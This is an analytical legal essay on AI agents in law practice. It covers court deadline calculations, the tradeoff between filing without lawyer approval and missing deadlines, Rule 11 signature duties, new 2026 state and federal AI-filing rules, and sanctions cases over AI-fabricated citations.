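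Courts have already considered what happens when a lawyer relies on someone else to work out a deadline. In the Ninth Circuit's *Pincay v. Andrews* (2004), a large firm had what it believed was a sophisticated system for tracking deadlines. A paralegal misread the rule on appeals and told the lawyer that the client had 60 days. That period applies when the federal government is a party. It was not, so the client had 30 days. The firm discovered the mistake when the other side treated the judgment as final in a related bankruptcy. The firm asked for an extension within the 30 days allowed for such requests, and the trial judge granted it.

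Two of the three appeals judges who first heard the case decided that a lawyer's reliance on a paralegal for this task was inexcusable as a matter of law. A larger panel of the same court disagreed, observing that trained specialists may calculate deadlines more accurately than lawyers who each do it themselves, and that the lawyer remains responsible for the error either way. The panel refused to set a fixed rule about which mistakes a judge may excuse.

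A firm whose software miscalculates a deadline could use much of this reasoning, but the decision gives it no right to an extension. The court called the mistake "egregious" and said it would have had difficulty overturning a refusal. In a First Circuit case, a lawyer made the same 60-day mistake and asked for more time three days after the deadline, but the trial judge refused.

Judge Berzon, who agreed with the result in Pincay, thought the failure of a generally well-designed calendaring system was a better excuse than letting court orders accumulate unread. That distinction would favour a firm that had tested its agent and could prove it. Other appeals courts had been stricter about mistakes of law, and the Ninth Circuit noted that California and Arizona did not allow extra time to appeal for excusable neglect. A client could therefore lose the chance to appeal in a California state court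 because of a software error that a federal court could excuse.

In *Two-Way Media LLC v. AT&T, Inc* (Federal Circuit, 2015), a jury had found that AT&T infringed two patents. On 22 November 2013, the trial judge denied four motions by AT&T to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Three of the orders also allowed AT&T to file confidential papers under seal, and the court's email notices described those three only as granting that permission. Anyone who clicked the link to the orders could read that AT&T had lost. The court corrected the docket three days later but sent no new emails.

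AT&T's lawyers said they did not realise what had happened until 15 January 2014, after the deadline to appeal had passed. The trial judge refused to extend the deadline, and two of the three appeals judges upheld the refusal. The ABA Journal's *Oops! Mislabeled docket notices don't excuse blown deadline in $40M appeal* describes the case as a $40 million appeal. The notices had gone to 18 lawyers and assistants, some of whom had downloaded the full orders. On the same day, the court had also sent a correctly labelled order making AT&T pay costs, which normally go to the winner. The majority held that the trial judge could reasonably expect the lawyers to read the orders or check the docket.

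An agent that relies on the description in an email would repeat AT&T's mistake, even if its arithmetic were correct. An agent that opens every order and reads it to the end might have saved the appeal. But it also creates a risk for the firm, because its download of an order would probably count as notice. The court held that AT&T had received notice of the orders even if nobody had read them. If the download did count, the lawyers could not use the separate procedure for parties who never received notice of a judgment.

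### Counting from 4 December 2026

Suppose a federal trial court enters a civil judgment on Friday 4 December 2026 in a case that involves no federal agency or official. The losing party may want to appeal or ask for a new trial.

The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) gives 30 days from entry of the judgment to file a notice of appeal. Under the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 26. Computing and Extending Time* (2026), the lawyer leaves out that day and counts every day after it, including weekends and holidays. If the last day falls on a weekend or legal holiday, the period continues to the next day that is neither.

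Saturday 5 December is therefore day 1. Day 30 is Sunday 3 January 2027, so the time to appeal runs until the end of Monday 4 January.

Civil Rule 59 gives a party 28 days to move for a new trial or a change to the judgment. Day 28 is Friday 1 January, which the Northern District of California's *Court Holidays* lists as New Year's Day. Because the period can't end on a holiday or weekend, it also ends on Monday 4 January.

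Having both deadlines on one day removes a small safety margin. Usually, a lawyer who files a Rule 59 motion a day late still has a little time to appeal. Here, a lawyer who files the motion on 5 January has missed both deadlines. A timely motion makes the time to appeal run from the judge's decision on the motion, but a late one does not.

Lawyers have lost appeals by missing deadlines. Pincay describes Prizevoits v. Indiana Bell (1996), in which a lawyer missed the Rule 59 deadline and asked for an extension that the judge had no power to grant. The time to appeal expired while the request was pending. In Midwest Employers v. Williams (1998), a Fifth Circuit case, the lawyer added the extra days allowed for papers served by mail, but the period ran from the entry of the judgment.

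A party who misses the 4 January deadline has until Wednesday 3 February 2027, 30 days after the period ended, to ask for more time to appeal. A cautious lawyer would file the request by 2 February in case the other side argues that the count should start from Sunday 3 January. If the judge grants the extension, the new deadline can be no later than 3 February or 14 days after the order, whichever is later.

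A party can appeal without permission until 4 January, or with the court's permission if it asks by 3 February. After that, the right to appeal is normally lost. However, a party who did not receive notice of the judgment within 21 days has until 2 June 2027 or 14 days after receiving notice, whichever comes first, to ask the court to reopen the period. The judge must find that reopening it would not unfairly harm anyone.

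An agent could go wrong in several ways even if it counts perfectly:

| Mistake | Date in the calendar for the appeal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the 60-day period for government cases | Tuesday 2 February | Too late, with one day left to ask for an extension |
| Adding three days for service by mail | Thursday 7 January | Too late |
| Counting from Monday 7 December, when the agent read the notice | Wednesday 6 January | Too late |
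| Moving back from a weekend or holiday instead of forward | Thursday 31 December | Early, but harmless |
| Treating 30 days as one calendar month | Monday 4 January | Correct by luck |

Most of these are mistakes about which rule or event applies, so a program that leaves the arithmetic to fixed code would still make them. Testing could also fail to catch the last one. If the court had entered the judgment on Tuesday 1 December, the deadline would be Thursday 31 December. An agent that counted a calendar month would reach New Year's Day, move forward to 4 January and miss the deadline to appeal.

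Holidays complicate filing deadlines because a court's closure does not always extend them. TypeLaw, which sells software for preparing court documents, notes in *2026 Court Holidays* that some courts close on 31 December even though it is not a federal holiday. According to TypeLaw's *2025 Court Holidays to be Aware of When Calculating Filing Deadlines*, the federal court in Rhode Island planned to close on the day after Thanksgiving but classed the closure as administrative leave, so the day might not count as a holiday for deadlines. The national day of mourning for President Carter did count as a holiday, but a calendar prepared a year earlier would not have included it.

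Language models may also have learned rules that no longer apply. Before December 2009, a party had only 10 days to file a Rule 59 motion, not counting weekends and holidays. WisBlawg's *The New Federal Time Computation Amendments of 2009* (2009) describes the change to a "days are days" approach, but thousands of older opinions still use the old method. For this judgment, the old method gives a deadline of Friday 18 December. A deadline that is too early can also cause harm, because on 21 December the agent could tell the lawyer that it was too late to seek a new trial when two weeks remained.

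The notice of appeal goes to the trial court, where the last day for electronic filing ends at midnight in that court's time zone. An agent set to California time would place the deadline for a New York case three hours too late.

### Acting wrongly and waiting too long

An agent can harm a client by filing something it should not have filed, or by missing a filing deadline, for example while waiting for a lawyer's approval. Requiring the agent to always wait for approval prevents the first harm but makes the second more likely.

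Suppose that at 4 p.m. on 4 January the agent has a correct notice of appeal ready and asks the lawyer to approve it. The lawyer is on a flight and doesn't see the message until the next morning. If the agent works like InfoTrack's filing service, the notice is still a saved draft, the deadline has passed, and the client now needs the judge's permission to appeal.

If the agent had filed the notice without approval and the client turned out not to want an appeal, the lawyer could ask to withdraw it, though the client might lose the filing fee. Under Rule 4, the notice would also give every other party another 14 days to appeal. The fourteenth day after 4 January is Martin Luther King Jr. Day, so the opponent would have until Tuesday 19 January to challenge any part of the judgment it had lost. Withdrawing the client's appeal would not ordinarily end the opponent's. For a client who did want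 to appeal, these consequences are minor compared with losing the chance to do so.

A settlement or a second voluntary dismissal is different, because acting without approval could end the client's claim, while waiting until the next morning for a lawyer who is on a plane usually does little harm. A motion to dismiss is risky either way, since an incomplete motion can lose a defence and a late one can lead to a default judgment. With requests for admission, the agent may be able to avoid choosing between acting without approval and missing the deadline, if it alerts the lawyer early enough to ask the other side for more time. Rule 36 lets the parties agree on a longer period for these requests, but they cannot extend the time to appeal by agreement.

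A judge might excuse a delay caused by an unanswered approval request. In the example, the delay is only a few hours, the other side has probably not suffered, and the firm acted in good faith. The reason for the delay is harder to excuse, because the firm chose the approval process and could have arranged for a second lawyer to answer. After Two-Way Media, it would be hard to argue that an unread request from the firm's own software is a better excuse than an unread court order. Under Pincay, the firm might still be excused if the system had worked well before and the trial judge is willing to be lenient.

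Lawyers can avoid much of this risk for a notice of appeal. If the client has already decided to appeal, the lawyer can approve the notice in December. Rule 4 gives effect even to a notice filed after the judge announces a decision but before the judgment is entered on the docket. Lawyers sometimes have a good reason to wait, because the notice starts the time for submitting the record and the brief, as the Harvard Law Review's comment on Bowles, *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), explains. Waiting until 4 January may therefore give the lawyer up to a month more to write, but the agent can still ask for a decision on 7 December and leave four weeks for an answer.

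## What a lawyer's signature certifies

A notice of appeal is easy to approve in advance because it does little more than identify the parties, the judgment and the court. A brief contains arguments, facts and citations, and the lawyer who signs it vouches for them. In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure defines what the signature certifies and who can be sanctioned for a false certification.

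### The signature and the four certifications

Rule 11(a), reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, requires at least one attorney of record (a lawyer who has formally appeared in the case) to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer or party corrects the omission promptly after being told of it.

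Rule 11(b) attaches a certification to "presenting" a paper, which covers signing, filing, submitting and later advocating it. The person who presents the paper certifies four things, to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, after an inquiry that was reasonable under the circumstances:

- the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- its legal contentions are warranted by existing law, or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law;
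- its factual contentions have evidentiary support or, if the paper specifically marks them, will probably have it after further investigation;
- its denials of fact are warranted on the evidence or, if the paper specifically marks them, rest reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

Citations do not appear on this list. Citing a fabricated case usually still breaches the rule, because it leaves a legal contention without support. But if a brief states the law correctly and cites an invented case for it, the contention is warranted even though the citation is false. In proposing an amendment, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, observed that some judges see a gap in Rule 11 (Barksdale (2026), in *Rules Suggestion*).

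The inquiry has to be reasonable by an objective standard, so an honest belief is not enough. The rule's drafters suggested in 1983 that judges consider how much time the signer had and whether the signer had to rely on the client for the facts or depended on another lawyer. Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications (1991) shows how little work an inquiry sometimes takes. A publisher accused a competitor of copying ten deliberate errors from its directories. After an hour on the telephone, the judge's law clerk found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a penalty against the publisher itself, because a client who signs a paper also takes on a personal duty to certify it. The Court did not decide whether the signatures of the publisher's human agents counted as the publisher's own.

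Under Rule 11(c), an opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion on the lawyer and then wait 21 days before filing it. If the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time, the opponent cannot file the motion. This gives the lawyer a chance to correct a fabricated citation that the opponent finds first. If the judge finds it first and orders the lawyer to explain the paper, the lawyer has no right to that 21-day period. As with a request for admission, the period still runs out if an agent archives the motion without anyone reading it.

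According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a judge can penalise the lawyer, the law firm and the client. The penalty must be no harsher than necessary to deter a repetition, and the judge cannot impose a monetary penalty on a client who has a lawyer for the lawyer's frivolous legal arguments. Rule 11 does not apply to discovery papers, which have their own signature requirement under Rule 26(g).

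### Why the duty is personal

The leading case on whose duty this is remains the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Northern Calloway sued Marvel and others for using his film script without permission. His lawyer, Ray LeFlore, alleged that the defendants had forged Calloway's signature on documents that gave them an option on the work. The trial judge found too little evidence of forgery to send that claim to the jury, and Calloway lost on everything else. During the case LeFlore had formed a partnership with Radovan Pavelic, and he signed the later papers in the firm's name, "By /s/ Ray L. LeFlore". The judge ordered the firm to pay $100,000 for failing to investigate the forgery claim. He later made LeFlore responsible for half of it, because the firm had not existed for much of the case.

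The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the firm owed nothing. The rule then penalised "the person who signed", which Justice Scalia read to mean the individual. He thought the rule departed from ordinary partnership law, which lets people delegate work and makes the firm liable for it. The signing lawyer "cannot leave it to some trusted subordinate" to decide whether the paper is sound, because the signature also represents that the lawyer has applied their own judgment. Justice Marshall, dissenting, saw no conflict in holding both the signer and the firm accountable. He thought a penalty on the firm might sometimes deter best, by encouraging it to monitor its lawyers.

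Marshall's view on firms prevailed in December 1993, when an amendment to Rule 11 made law firms jointly responsible for violations by their partners, associates and employees, absent exceptional circumstances. The amendment also introduced the 21-day period and made sanctions optional instead of mandatory. The drafters' notes, reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, describe the revision as a remedy for problems with the 1983 version.

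Joint responsibility matters when firms use AI agents because a junior lawyer often has no say in which agent the firm installs or what permissions the agent gets. If the agent files a bad paper under that lawyer's name, the firm would ordinarily share the penalty.

The personal duty Scalia described probably survives, though the rule's text supports it a little less than it did in 1989. The version he interpreted made signers certify that they had "read" the paper, and the 1993 version omits those words. But the drafters' notes mention Pavelic only when discussing firms' liability, and a lawyer could seldom make a reasonable inquiry into a brief without reading it.

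### The argument that an agent cannot certify

Rule 11 and Pavelic together support an argument against letting an agent sign and file without a lawyer's involvement:

1. A certification reports that a person believes certain things about a paper, and that the belief follows a reasonable inquiry.
2. An AI agent cannot make that report, because it holds no licence and bears no penalty.
3. When an agent enters a lawyer's signature and files the paper, the law attributes the certification to the lawyer.
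4. If no human has made an inquiry, the lawyer has no belief of the required kind.
5. The certification is therefore false from the moment of filing.

The wording of Rule 11(b) supports the claim that a certification reports a belief formed after inquiry. Courts disagree about whether a lawyer who made no inquiry can be sanctioned if the paper is sound. In Garr v. U.S. Healthcare (1994), the Third Circuit upheld sanctions against two lawyers who had signed complaints closely copied from another lawyer's and relied on his research. It did so because they had not made their own inquiry, without deciding that the complaints lacked merit. The Ninth Circuit, however, has held that a judge cannot sanction a lawyer for a well-founded complaint merely because the inquiry behind it was inadequate (In re Keegan Management, 1996). If an agent files a flawless complaint that no lawyer has read, the certification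 is untrue in both circuits, but a lawyer in California would have a good defence to sanctions, while a lawyer in Pennsylvania might not.

An AI agent cannot certify a court paper under Rule 11 because the rule allows only an attorney or an unrepresented party to do so, and an agent is neither. The agent's lack of a law licence is a weaker reason, since people who represent themselves certify their own papers without one. The limit on who may certify applies whether or not software can believe anything.

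The argument about penalties is stronger. A judge can forbid a firm to use a program, but penalties can deter only the people who run the program.

Software may well be more thorough than a tired associate at checking whether a cited case exists, and a lawyer who reads a good checker's report has probably made a reasonable inquiry on that point. But the checker is part of the lawyer's inquiry, much as a legal database is, and the lawyer still has to decide whether the result is good enough.

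A filing made through a lawyer's e-filing account might not count as the lawyer's if the lawyer never authorised it. Even then, a lawyer who learns of the filing and relies on it at a hearing certifies it, because "later advocating" a paper has the same effect as signing it.

The claim that no human has inquired needs the most care because it depends on the facts. Suppose a lawyer reads a brief closely on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent replaces two citations and files it. The lawyer made an inquiry, but not into the version that was filed. Now suppose the two sides agree by telephone to a two-week extension, and the agent writes and files a short motion describing the agreement. The lawyer has never read the motion but knows from personal knowledge that everything in it is true. Under the current Rule 11, which no longer mentions reading, the certification could be true. The argument is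 therefore strong for briefs and complaints, but weaker for short routine papers whose entire content the lawyer already knows.

### Staff who file under a lawyer's name

Lawyers have long let secretaries and paralegals submit papers, and some let them type the lawyer's signature too. If that is acceptable, it may seem odd to object when software does the same.

Someone else may upload a brief that the lawyer has read and approved, because submitting a paper and certifying it are different acts. Under Pavelic, a trusted subordinate's work is no substitute for the lawyer's own reading. Lawyers who relied on staff instead of reading their briefs may have escaped notice because the staff did careful work.

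Partners who sign briefs researched by associates are a harder comparison. Few of them read every case the brief cites, and few judges penalise them if the brief is right. A lawyer could argue that relying on an agent deserves the same tolerance once the agent is as accurate as an associate. The drafters' 1983 list partly answers this argument, because it includes reliance on another member of the bar. An associate's research counts as a lawyer's inquiry, and the associate could lose a licence over it, but when an agent does the research, nobody in that position has looked at the cases.

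### New York, Florida and California

Three of the largest states adopted rules in 2026 that address this problem, and they chose different solutions.

New York's Part 161 took effect on 1 June. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets out a policy that courts should neither prohibit the use of AI to prepare papers nor require lawyers to disclose it, because a filer's existing duties apply whatever tools they use. A certification about AI appears only in a model rule, which courts may adopt if they want their own rule. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review it carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. The signature then certifies that the review took place and that the paper contains no fabrication.

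The certification applies only in courts that have adopted the model rule, so a lawyer has to check whether the particular court has done so. In June the New York State Unified Court System (2026) told lawyers that Part 161 requires those who use AI to review their papers carefully, which could be misread to mean that the certification already applies across the state. The practical difference may be small, since a New York signature already certifies that a paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous argument. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* also concludes that Part 161 largely reflects existing duties.

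The Florida Supreme Court amended the state's general signature rule, which does not mention AI, in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). A signature now also certifies that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The change took effect on 15 June and also applies to people without lawyers. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

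The signer represents that the authorities exist and are accurately cited, not that anybody verified them. The rule does not qualify this representation with the words "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", as it does the older representation that there are good grounds for the document. Under a literal reading, a lawyer who checked every case against a faulty database would still have made a false representation, although a judge could take the lawyer's care into account when choosing a penalty. It is unclear whether a real case counts as "accurately cited" if it does not support the sentence it follows.

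Under an older part of the Florida rule, which matters more for agents, every signer represents that they have read the document. The motion about the agreed extension might satisfy Rule 11, but it would breach this rule if the lawyer had not read it, even if it was accurate.

The governor signed California's Senate Bill 574, by Senator Thomas Umberg, on 30 September as chapter 858 of the year's statutes, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which reproduces the final text. On the state's usual timetable, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI and requires those who use it to take reasonable steps to verify its output. They must also disclose its use to the court "for all documents submitted". A separate provision, in the state's counterpart to Rule 11, bars any court paper from containing a citation that "an attorney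 responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified".

Legislators changed that last provision several times. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) analysed a version in July that required the responsible attorney to personally read and verify each citation. It also described an agreed amendment under which the lawyer who filed the paper would certify that they or an attorney under their supervision had read every case. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* reports a later change from "the attorney" to "an attorney", and the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that legislators then removed "read" as well. A partner can therefore probably rely on an associate's check if the associate also counts as responsible for the submission. It is unclear whether a lawyer who runs a citation checker and looks at the result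 has "personally" verified a case, but the removal of "read" makes that reading more plausible.

Under the new citation provision, California gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper, even when the judge has started the sanctions process. Federal Rule 11 does not give lawyers that time when the judge starts the process. The bill also seems to contain a drafting error. The old statute protected clients from monetary sanctions for their lawyers' frivolous legal arguments by referring to paragraph (2) of the certification. The bill renumbered the certification, and paragraph (2) is now the citation provision. Read literally, the statute now protects clients from monetary sanctions for unverified citations but not for frivolous arguments. A court might well correct this by interpretation.

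### Disclosure of AI use, and the alternative

A disclosure rule requires filers to tell the court that they used AI, while a certification rule requires them to vouch for the filing. In the Northern District of Texas, which requires disclosure, a brief must reveal the use of generative AI on its first page under a set heading, and the judge can order the filer to identify the parts that AI helped to prepare (Yeary, 2026). Other courts combine the two. In the District of Colorado, one judge's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires a statement signed by everyone who helped to draft the filing. If they used AI, they certify that a human personally reviewed the language it drafted, even if someone edited it afterwards, and that every citation refers to real authority.

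If lawyers must disclose their use of AI, the judge and the opponent know which papers to check most closely, and the lawyers may use AI more carefully. Disclosure can also help a court learn how mistakes arise, which certification alone cannot do.

The main objection to disclosure is that it becomes less informative as AI becomes more common. If nearly every brief carries the same heading, it no longer helps a judge choose what to check. Courts also have to define the technology. Before Florida's statewide rule, the 15th Judicial Circuit of Florida required filers to name the generative AI program they had used, and had to distinguish such programs from "traditional" tools such as Westlaw Precision and spelling checkers. That distinction is hard to maintain as research services add generative features. The Florida Supreme Court called local orders of this kind reasonable but worried about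 a patchwork of differing local rules, and it barred the state's lower courts from imposing their own disclosure or certification requirements for AI. Federal judge Gabriel Fuentes withdrew his AI order because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

Certification focuses on whether the filing is reliable, and it need not define AI. It also simplifies enforcement, because a judge who finds an invented case can point to a specific false statement. Critics reply that lawyers already have these duties, an argument that persuaded the Fifth Circuit to drop a proposed AI rule in 2024. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), citing a Reuters interview, reports that the Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged the same duties in explaining his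 court's proposal but said the court kept seeing filers ignore them.

A certificate is also weaker when an agent prepares the filing, because software that can type "/s/" can also type "the undersigned has personally reviewed every citation", whether or not anyone did. A disclosure is slightly more reliable, because an agent can accurately record its own involvement. Certification still seems the better general rule for text, since it applies even when the technology changes. Disclosure would be more useful if it covered something judges cannot see on the page, such as the fact that no human approved the filing, but none of these rules clearly requires that.

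### What the federal courts have done

The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in Denver, posted a final rule on 20 November 2026 requiring lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations in filings that use AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The certificate therefore probably also discloses that AI was used. From the start of 2027, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose financial penalties. Henderson also reports researcher Damien Charlotin's finding that the number of cases with hallucinated citations has fallen worldwide in 2026, which Charlotin attributes to greater awareness and better models. If that trend continues, the case for special citation rules will weaken.

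State courts are taking similar steps. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges now require filers to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. A committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court is also considering a verification rule (Couloumbis, 2026, *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers*).

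Rule 11 has not changed. Barksdale's proposal of May 2026 would add a fifth certification, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". She took the words from Florida, but in Rule 11 the opening phrase would limit them to what the signer believes after reasonable inquiry. A careful lawyer misled by a faulty database would therefore not violate her version. It also omits Florida's representation that the signer has read the document.

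The federal committee on civil rules was due to consider the proposal in October, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*, but no amendment had followed by early December. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules, partly because of the burden on litigators and partly because AI is hard to define. Barksdale's wording does not mention AI, so it avoids the problem of defining it. Even a popular amendment usually takes about three years to pass through the committees, the Supreme Court and Congress.

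### An agent that files what a human wrote

Nearly all the new rules respond to fabricated citations. To see whether they also cover an agent's actions, suppose an associate writes a motion without AI and checks every case it cites. The partner who will sign it has told an agent to file whatever appears in a folder named "final". The associate puts the motion there a day early. The agent adds the partner's "/s/" and files the motion before the partner has read it.

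| Rule | Does it reach this filing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Yes, if the instruction authorised the filing | The partner certified the motion without inquiring into it |
| Barksdale's proposed addition | It applies, but the motion complies | The authorities exist |
| Tenth Circuit rule | Probably not | It concerns filings that use AI, and a human checked the authorities anyway |
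| Northern District of Texas rule | Probably not | AI prepared no part of the argument |
| Connecticut requirement | No | AI produced no citation or evidence |
| New York model rule | Doubtful | It applies to the use of AI "in preparing" a paper |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Yes | The partner represented that they had read the motion |
| California SB 574 | Possibly | The ban on delegation may cover the decision to file |

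New York's definition of AI includes systems that make decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", which describes an agent well. The word "preparing" is harder to apply. Filling in the signature block arguably counts as helping to prepare a paper, but only uploading it does not.

California's statute could apply most broadly, because its ban covers the "practice of law", which it does not define, and not just the writing of documents. If filing is clerical work, the partner did not delegate the practice of law, and the associate's check satisfies the citation provision. If deciding that a motion is ready for the court is part of practising law, which seems the better view, the partner delegated that decision to software by giving the agent the folder. It is also unclear whether the duty to disclose applies, since the partner used generative AI to submit the motion but not to write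 it. Until a court rules, a cautious California lawyer would let the agent upload documents but decide personally when each one is ready to file.

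## Whom courts sanction for AI errors, and on what ground

In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for relying on cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line appeals courts now quote to lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions about content that AI has invented. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by that date. Most of the cases in the database involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

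Matthew Lee, an English barrister, maintains a smaller collection of UK cases, which reached 100 entries in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). On a provisional count, 64% concern people without lawyers and 18% lawyers or their teams. The rest are mixed or unclear.

American courts usually penalise the lawyer who signed the filing, but some have also penalised colleagues and clients. Most decisions rest on Rule 11 or a state counterpart. A federal judge can also punish bad faith in the court's own proceedings under its inherent power. A federal statute lets the judge charge a lawyer for the costs of multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously".

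### The lawyer who signs

In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla ended Affable Avenue's defence because of what its lawyer, Steven Feldman, had filed. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued Affable Avenue and other sellers for trademark infringement. Feldman filed a motion to dismiss in June 2025. A lawyer for another defendant checked the brief and found that it cited at least 13 cases that did not exist. Eight other cases were real but did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

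The judge ordered Feldman to explain. His written answer attributed a quotation to Mata that came from an article about the case. Before the hearing, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case.

Feldman testified that he had no time to visit a law library to use the research service Westlaw, and that he had instead put the brief through three rounds of AI review. The judge did not believe most of his account. She held that he had broken Rule 11 even if all of it was true, because he had cited cases without reading them.

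Failla relied on Park v. Kim (2024), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they cite. Lawyers in federal courts there therefore cannot rely only on a clean report from a citation checker, however accurate the checker is.

Because the judge had started the sanctions process herself, she also had to find that Feldman acted in bad faith. She found that he either knew the citations were false or consciously avoided finding out. Conscious avoidance means being aware of a high probability that something is true and choosing not to confirm it. She struck out Affable's motion, entered a default judgment against the company and allowed the other defendant's lawyer to claim his fees, which a later order set at nearly $39,000.

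In Rivera, the federal court for the Northern District of Alabama imposed a three-month suspension and more than $47,000 in fees. Such a suspension bars the lawyer from practising before that court but does not suspend their state licence.

Some courts sanction lawyers without finding bad faith. In the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land* (2025), Amir Mostafavi represented a leasing agent who had lost an employment case. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Mostafavi had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then checked it with Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. He told the court he had not known that AI could invent legal authority. The court accepted this but still ordered him to pay $10,000, because the appeal was frivolous and the brief broke the court's rules. It called the amount "conservative"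 and took account of his remorse.

Mostafavi also argued that his legal points were sound even where the citations were wrong, an argument that the wording of Rule 11 leaves open too. The California Court of Appeal rejected it because the points were not sound and because the court had no duty to find real cases for a lawyer who had cited invented ones.

Using an established legal product is not a defence either. Charlotin lists a $2,500 sanction in Chaney v. Transdev Services (2026), where the lawyer used an AI tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* warns lawyers not to assume that products from established legal providers cannot fabricate authority.

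### Co-counsel and local counsel

Several lawyers often sign a brief that only one or two of them wrote. In February 2026, Judge Julie Robinson in Kansas held that all five lawyers who signed two briefs for Lexos Media IP, a patent owner suing Overstock.com, had broken Rule 11. Only one had used AI, but the others were responsible for failing to check the result (Merken, *Judge fines lawyers $12,000 over AI-generated submissions in patent case*).

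The judge divided the $12,000 unequally. Seth, who had used AI, paid $5,000 and had to report the matter to his licensing authorities. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* gives the other amounts. Christopher Joe and Kenneth Kula, of Buether Joe & Counselors, paid $3,000 each. Joe also had to describe the firm's checking procedures to the court. David Cooper, from a different firm, paid $1,000, and Michael Doell, also of Buether Joe, paid nothing.

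Doell could violate Rule 11 without being fined because sanctions under the rule are optional and meant to deter. A lawyer who puts unchecked AI text into a brief probably needs more deterrence than a colleague who trusted that lawyer, which helps explain why Seth received the largest fine.

A lawyer who has not signed can also be responsible, but on a different ground. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a federal case in Oregon, Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers over the family winery. Stephen Brigandi, a California lawyer with permission to appear in this one case, handled the briefing. Timothy Murphy, an Oregon lawyer, served as local counsel. Three briefs in early 2025 cited 15 nonexistent cases.

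Murphy said he had only glanced at the first motion, three days after Brigandi filed it, and had not reviewed the later briefs. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke found that this broke a local rule requiring local counsel to "meaningfully participate" in the case. According to *Oregon AI Sanction*, an account by the legal data company Vaquill AI based on the court's orders, the judge also said that local counsel do not ordinarily have to confirm the lead lawyer's citations. Murphy was therefore at fault for exercising no oversight, but would not necessarily have been at fault for missing a fake case.

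Murphy had to pay $14,205.66, which was 15% of the other side's $94,704.38 in legal fees. That is more than the Kansas lawyers paid in total, mainly because the Couvrette order compensated an opponent.

### The client

A judge can end a client's case even though Rule 11 bars fining clients for their lawyers' legal arguments. In Couvrette, Judge Clarke refused to fine the plaintiffs but dismissed their claims permanently. Couvrette had been seeking $12 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

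The judge had some evidence against Couvrette herself. The defendants described her as someone who often litigated without a lawyer and had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and neither she nor her lawyers offered evidence to the contrary. In Flycatcher, the judge did not find that Affable had known about the false citations, but she entered judgment against the company, citing the rule in Link v. Wabash Railroad that a client is bound by its lawyer's acts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company's remaining remedy is presumably a malpractice claim.

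The Noland court was more lenient towards the client. It could have dismissed the appeal, but decided it on the merits because nothing indicated that she had known about the errors and because her opponents had already answered her arguments.

The lawyers' conduct helps reconcile the two decisions. Courts in New York weigh five factors before ending a case as a sanction: bad faith, harm to the other side, a pattern of misconduct, whether anyone corrected it, and the risk of repetition. Judge Failla considered the pattern especially important, and Feldman had kept filing false citations after the judge warned him. Mostafavi expressed remorse, and the court accepted that his conduct was unintentional. A client is therefore most likely to lose a case as a sanction after the court has first warned the lawyer, particularly if the lawyer leaves the same tool running with the same settings.

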